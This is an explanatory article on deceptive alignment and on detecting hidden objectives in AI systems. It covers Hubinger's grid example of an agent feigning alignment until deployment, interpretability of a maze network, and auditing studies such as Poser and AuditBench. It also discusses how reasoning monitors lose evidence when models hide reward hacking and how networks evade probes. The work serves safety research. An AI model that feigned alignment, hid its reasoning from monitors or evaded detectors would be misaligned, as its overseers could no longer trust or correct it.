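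A simulation can leave out the situation that would reveal a proxy objective. Testers of the vacuum-cleaning robot that seeks dust might vary the furniture, the lighting and the amount of dirt in thousands of simulated rooms but never put a plant pot within its reach. They would need some idea of the proxy beforehand to think of including one.

### Deceptive alignment

Everything so far assumes that a proxy affects behaviour whenever it conflicts with the training score. Deceptive alignment breaks this assumption, because the model scores well in order to keep its own objective from being changed. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it:

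1. The objective extends across parameter updates, so that the model cares about what happens after training has changed it. A model that cares only about the current episode would pursue its own objective immediately, and training could correct it.
2. The model knows that training selects it for some objective, and roughly which one. Otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end, because training stops or because of something it does itself. If it expected the threat to last for ever, waiting would gain it nothing.

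Their grid example meets all three. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent correctly predicts that going to B in either of the two training episodes would lead to an update that replaces this objective. The table compares its options.

| Strategy | Training 1 | Training 2 | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Visits to B |
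|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Go to B in the second episode | A | B | A | A | A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

The third strategy is best for the agent, and in both training episodes it looks exactly like robust alignment. Suppose the developers add a test before deployment and retrain any agent that fails it. An agent that knows this treats the test as a third training episode and goes to A again. Moving corner B or adding new objects would not help, because the agent works out what the developers want and does that. In principle, a deceptively aligned model can pass any behavioural test that it recognises.

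Each condition might also fail to hold, and Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely. They say it is unclear when training would favour objectives that extend across parameter updates, though tasks with lasting consequences might favour them. A model trained on a wide range of text seems more likely to learn about its training process. The third condition depends on the model's expectations, which may be false. A model that wrongly believed training was over would reveal its objective while the developers could still act.

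The coin and cheese agents had no memory and trained on images of simple games, so they almost certainly met none of the conditions, and the behavioural evidence about them can be taken at face value. Such evidence is less reliable for language models in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for example, often mentioned during Apollo Research's evaluation that it might be in a test. Rosu and Wang note that current automated auditors often produce unrealistic investigations, which presumably makes tests easier to recognise. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a model is unaware of a test. These findings don't show that a model is deceptively aligned, because it can notice that a scenario looks artificial without behaving any differently.

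Suppose developers are choosing among 100 models, of which 75 are robustly aligned, 20 pursue ordinary proxies and 5 are deceptively aligned. A test that catches 90% of the ordinary proxy-seekers and none of the deceptive models would leave 75 robustly aligned models, 2 ordinary proxy-seekers and 5 deceptive models. The share of models with a wrong objective would fall from 25% to 8.5%, but the share that is deceptively aligned would rise from 5% to 6.1%. Repeating the same kind of test would not remove any of those five.

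## Looking for the objective inside the network

Even if a deceptively aligned model passes every behavioural test, it must differ internally from a robustly aligned one, because in some other situation the two would act differently. The same goes for ordinary proxies. Suppose two mice train in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. One computes its moves from the position of the cheese, $c(s)$, which it reads from the image $s$. The other computes them from the fixed position of the corner, $k$:

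$$a_1 = g(s, c(s)), \qquad a_2 = g(s, k)$$

Here $g$ is the skill both mice share, finding a way through the maze to a given target. In training $c(s) = k$, so the mice make the same moves. But if a researcher changed $c$ inside the first network and left the image alone, the first mouse would head for a different square. The second mouse's moves don't depend on $c$, so a similar edit to its network should have no effect.

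The researcher would have to find the variable first. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose a candidate, such as the position of the cheese, and make pairs of inputs that differ only in that respect.
2. Find activations that change with it, by eye or with a probe.
3. Change those activations while the network runs on an unaltered input, and see whether the agent heads for the new target.
4. Make a comparable change that should not matter, such as copying in the same activations from another maze with the cheese in the same place.
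5. Check that the agent is still competent. A mouse that finds its way round the walls to the new target has been redirected, whereas one that gets stuck may just have a damaged network.

Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban agent's plans, with random probes as the control, followed much the same logic.

Inspecting the network can also help researchers tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or has the right goal but mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probes an agent's internal representation of its surroundings, so that researchers can judge its moves against what it believes. Sometimes the absence of a variable is informative. Trinh and colleagues suspected that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all. If so, it could not have been pursuing coins, even clumsily, because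 nothing in the network could have responded to one.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A network may never use what a probe can read from it. The input image already contains everything there is to know about the cheese's position $X$, and each layer $h$ is computed from that image, so

$$I(X; h(s)) \le I(X; s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. No layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image does. *High-level interpretability*, an essay on detecting objectives in maze-solving networks, at first treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, until a commenter pointed this out. A probe score is closer to a measure of how easy the information is to extract. In the essay's own experiments, probes found the cheese better than chance even in a network with random weights, which was not pursuing anything.

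A variable that can be read from a network's activations can also be hard to edit. According to *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), earlier researchers struggled to intervene on features that linear probes had identified. The paper instead used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. Comparisons of mazes with and without a particular opening in a wall were hard to interpret because the opening might also change the correct path, so a feature that differed between the two mazes could represent the path rather than the opening.

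### The cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied the whole procedure to one of the cheese-maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this network's training, the cheese was placed within a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and nobody had deliberately built a goal into it.

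The researchers first tested the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was not simply seeking the corner. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that compared routes should care about steps, not distance through walls, so this looks more like a habit triggered by seeing cheese nearby. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, expected training to produce many motives tied to contexts, and this result fits that view.

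The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

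Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers took the direct path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, the mouse's probability of following the path at each step averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These are not success rates. At 0.695 a step, the mouse would follow a 20-step path without pause or detour only about 0.07% of the time, though it could still stray and recover. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

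Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations. A more cautious description is that they encode the cheese's location, which the network relies on to pursue it. Editing the channels changes where the network registers the cheese, but not how it responds to cheese it has registered. The researchers also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese, but it often behaved as if it could not see any. Adding the vector did not make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly.

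The corner, which is the proxy here, is less well understood. The researchers built a similar vector for it. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not push the mouse away, which is odd if the vector captures how strongly the network is drawn there. They found no channels for the corner like those for the cheese. They also did not show that the network compares routes, so the study is evidence of an internal variable that guides behaviour, not of a mesa-objective.

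*High-level interpretability* tested whether probes could tell such networks apart. It compared a cheese-seeking network, a corner-seeking one and one with random weights. Probes could read the cheese's position more easily from the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeker than from those of the other two. When the maze also contained a red gem, they could read no more about the gem from the cheese-seeker's later layers than from the random network's. An overseer who knew that the target was either cheese or a gem could therefore have correctly guessed which it was before the mouse moved.

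The probe can't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it, because a mouse that avoided cats would track a cat's position as closely as one that chased them. It also couldn't detect the goal of reaching the corner, because the corner's position was readable in all three networks. And the essay defines an objective as whatever criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses, which covers even a thermostat's set temperature, so finding one would not show that a network searches.

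### Pairs of language models that act alike

In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) built an early test of inspecting the internals of language models. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. Eighteen were always benign, while the other 18 misbehaved for money, reward or self-preservation when the scenario implied that nobody would catch them. Each benign model was paired with each misaligned one, giving 324 pairs, and the task was to identify the misaligned model in each pair using only prompts on which both gave the same answer.

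| Method | Pairs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the activations and see which model shifts towards misbehaviour | 98% |
| Train both models to misbehave and see which learns faster | 90% |
| See whose activations better match concepts such as security | 71% |
| Compare the models' confidence in their answers, without inspection | 64% |
| See which model attends more to facts about oversight | 46% |

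Guessing would score 50%. The noise method requires access to the activations, but researchers don't need to understand them. It may have worked partly because fine-tuning on about 1,200 examples had left the good behaviour easy to disrupt.

The researchers also looked for a direction in the activations that represented "it is safe to misbehave". When they added it to each model, they identified every pair correctly, which seemed even better than the previous method. But subtracting the direction or using noise instead worked equally well, so the direction probably did not represent what they had hoped. Without these controls, the perfect score would have looked like proof that they had found the variable that the misbehaviour depended on.

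### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever reward models rate highly. The model could state this objective but normally concealed it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. In another auditing game, auditors who could only test the models' behaviour could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

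Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents audit the same model many times with different tools. Marks (2025) reports in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning seemed to help most. He thought this might be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment, though with caveats.

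An important caveat is that the model's training data included documents that more or less explained its objective, so an auditor who found one, or got the model to recite it, would understand most of that objective. If a proxy developed because it earned a high score, there would be no such document to find. For an agent trained to reach cheese in a maze, for example, searching the training data could at best reveal that the cheese had always been in the corner.

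### Inspection against conversation

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, made the comparison on a larger scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or writing code that passes only the given tests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

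| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied pieces of raw text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Continuing answers that the tester has begun | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools each used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

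Inspection helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Under the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models taught through documents, but made little difference for models taught through conversations. When the training explicitly penalised confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points for document-taught models and 3.8 points for conversation-taught ones. The earlier result on the game model therefore looks less general, since that model had also learned from documents.

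Inspection did help in some cases. Among the document-taught models with weaker training against confession, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without inspection, by having the model continue varied raw text.

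An auditing agent can also fail to use evidence from inside a model. In the model that wrote code to pass only the given tests, the autoencoder found relevant features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. A better auditor might therefore get more from the same tools. Rosu and Wang found that training improved an auditor, although they did not isolate its use of inspection.

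An agent succeeds on AuditBench by naming a model's behaviour, such as flattery. A model can flatter everyone out of habit, without searching for the most flattering reply, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent can find mesa-objectives.

### Implanted and naturally occurring objectives

Researchers gave the models in these tests their objectives, and it is unclear how well such models represent ones that acquire a proxy by themselves. Marks considers the game model a good stand-in in several respects. It has a malign goal and hides it, and some of its bad behaviour arose by generalisation rather than direct training. But its complicated training left it less coherent than a realistic model. It was sometimes confused about its own objective, for instance taking a "reward model" to be a component of a language model.

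Implanted objectives could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a network's representations, whereas a proxy that developed throughout training might be spread more widely. The maze network gives some support to this worry, since researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese but not everything that did.

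Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Marks's essay, argued that questioning works very well on current models because they are bad at keeping secrets. He does not expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, AuditBench understates the relative value of inspection, because its behavioural tools benefit from a weakness that more capable models may lack. That is a reason to keep developing inspection, but it doesn't show that inspection would succeed where questioning fails. Inspection did not help on the AuditBench models that were hardest to question.

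Marks suggests also testing auditors on unintended faults, such as the reward hacking of Claude Sonnet 3.7 or the flattery of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so such tests can show that an auditor found something, but not how much it missed. For now, the most detailed internal evidence about a naturally learned proxy comes from small agents, and the evidence about large language models comes mainly from behaviours that researchers implanted.

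### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it without special tools. If a model lists several plans in its reasoning and picks the one most likely to satisfy the grader, the text shows both the search and its criterion, provided the model acts on what it writes. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that a language model that read o3-mini's reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was a weaker model, GPT-4o.

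A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of its motive. The small Qwen model that had learned to choose option A often worked out the right number and then chose A anyway, so its reasoning did not reveal the rule that determined its answer. The sentence "the tests only check three inputs" could come from a model whose objective is to pass the tests, to please the grader or to protect some other goal.

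Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
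| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's words would have seen a steep fall in hacking, while hacking in its solutions rose. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

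Training may have weakened whatever produced the penalised words without affecting the shortcuts, so the result doesn't show that the model decided to hide anything. Either way, a monitor loses the same evidence. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, which nobody had noticed because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. The better a model is at this, the less a monitor can infer from an innocent-looking explanation.

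### Selecting models by their internals

If researchers could read a model's objective reliably, they could use it during training. Colognese, in *Towards a solution to the alignment problem*, explores an idealised version in which developers detect and evaluate all the objectives of every system that training produces. This would address unidentifiability directly. The cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker earn the same score in training, but developers could subtract a penalty $D(\theta)$ whenever a detector found the wrong objective:

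$$J(\theta) - \lambda D(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Gradient descent can lower the penalty by changing the objective or by changing how the network represents it. If the detector is a linear probe for the corner's position, the network could learn to store that position in a form the probe can't read, and the mouse would still go to the corner. Which change occurs depends on which is easier for gradient descent to reach, and there is no general reason to expect that to be the change of objective.

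The loss of information can be put in terms of odds. After a model passes the detector,

$$\text{odds of a wrong objective} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong objective})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right objective})}$$

Suppose 20% of models have a wrong objective, and models with the right objective always pass. If the detector misses 10% of the bad models, a pass lowers the chance of a wrong objective to 2.4%. If training against the detector has raised the miss rate to 90%, a pass lowers it only to 18.4%. More models would pass whether training had fixed their objectives or made the detector miss more bad models, so developers could not tell from the pass rate alone which had happened.

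thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, draws the strict conclusion that developers should never train on the method they use to discover misbehaviour. The essay cites OpenAI's finding that, under enough optimisation pressure, models learn to hide their intent in their written reasoning. But *CoT Monitoring* also found that adding the monitor to the reward could produce more capable and better aligned agents when the pressure was low.

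Another argument for some training of this kind is that it can improve behaviour. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on the models' own good answers while adding noise to the activations. In scenarios where the models had misbehaved, the average probability of a good answer rose to 86%, about ten points higher than after the same fine-tuning without noise. However, a model trained to behave well under noise should also pass the noise test more easily, so passing would be weaker evidence than before.

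Developers could reduce the risk of training a network to evade a detector by using the detector only to choose among finished models. Picking one of eight models applies at most three bits of selection, far less than a penalty that acts on every weight at every training step. Retraining until a model passes applies more selection, because each attempt is another chance to produce a model that the detector misses. Developers could also keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checks, which helps if the two detectors fail on different models. If both are linear probes on the same layer, a network that has learned to evade one may well evade the other.
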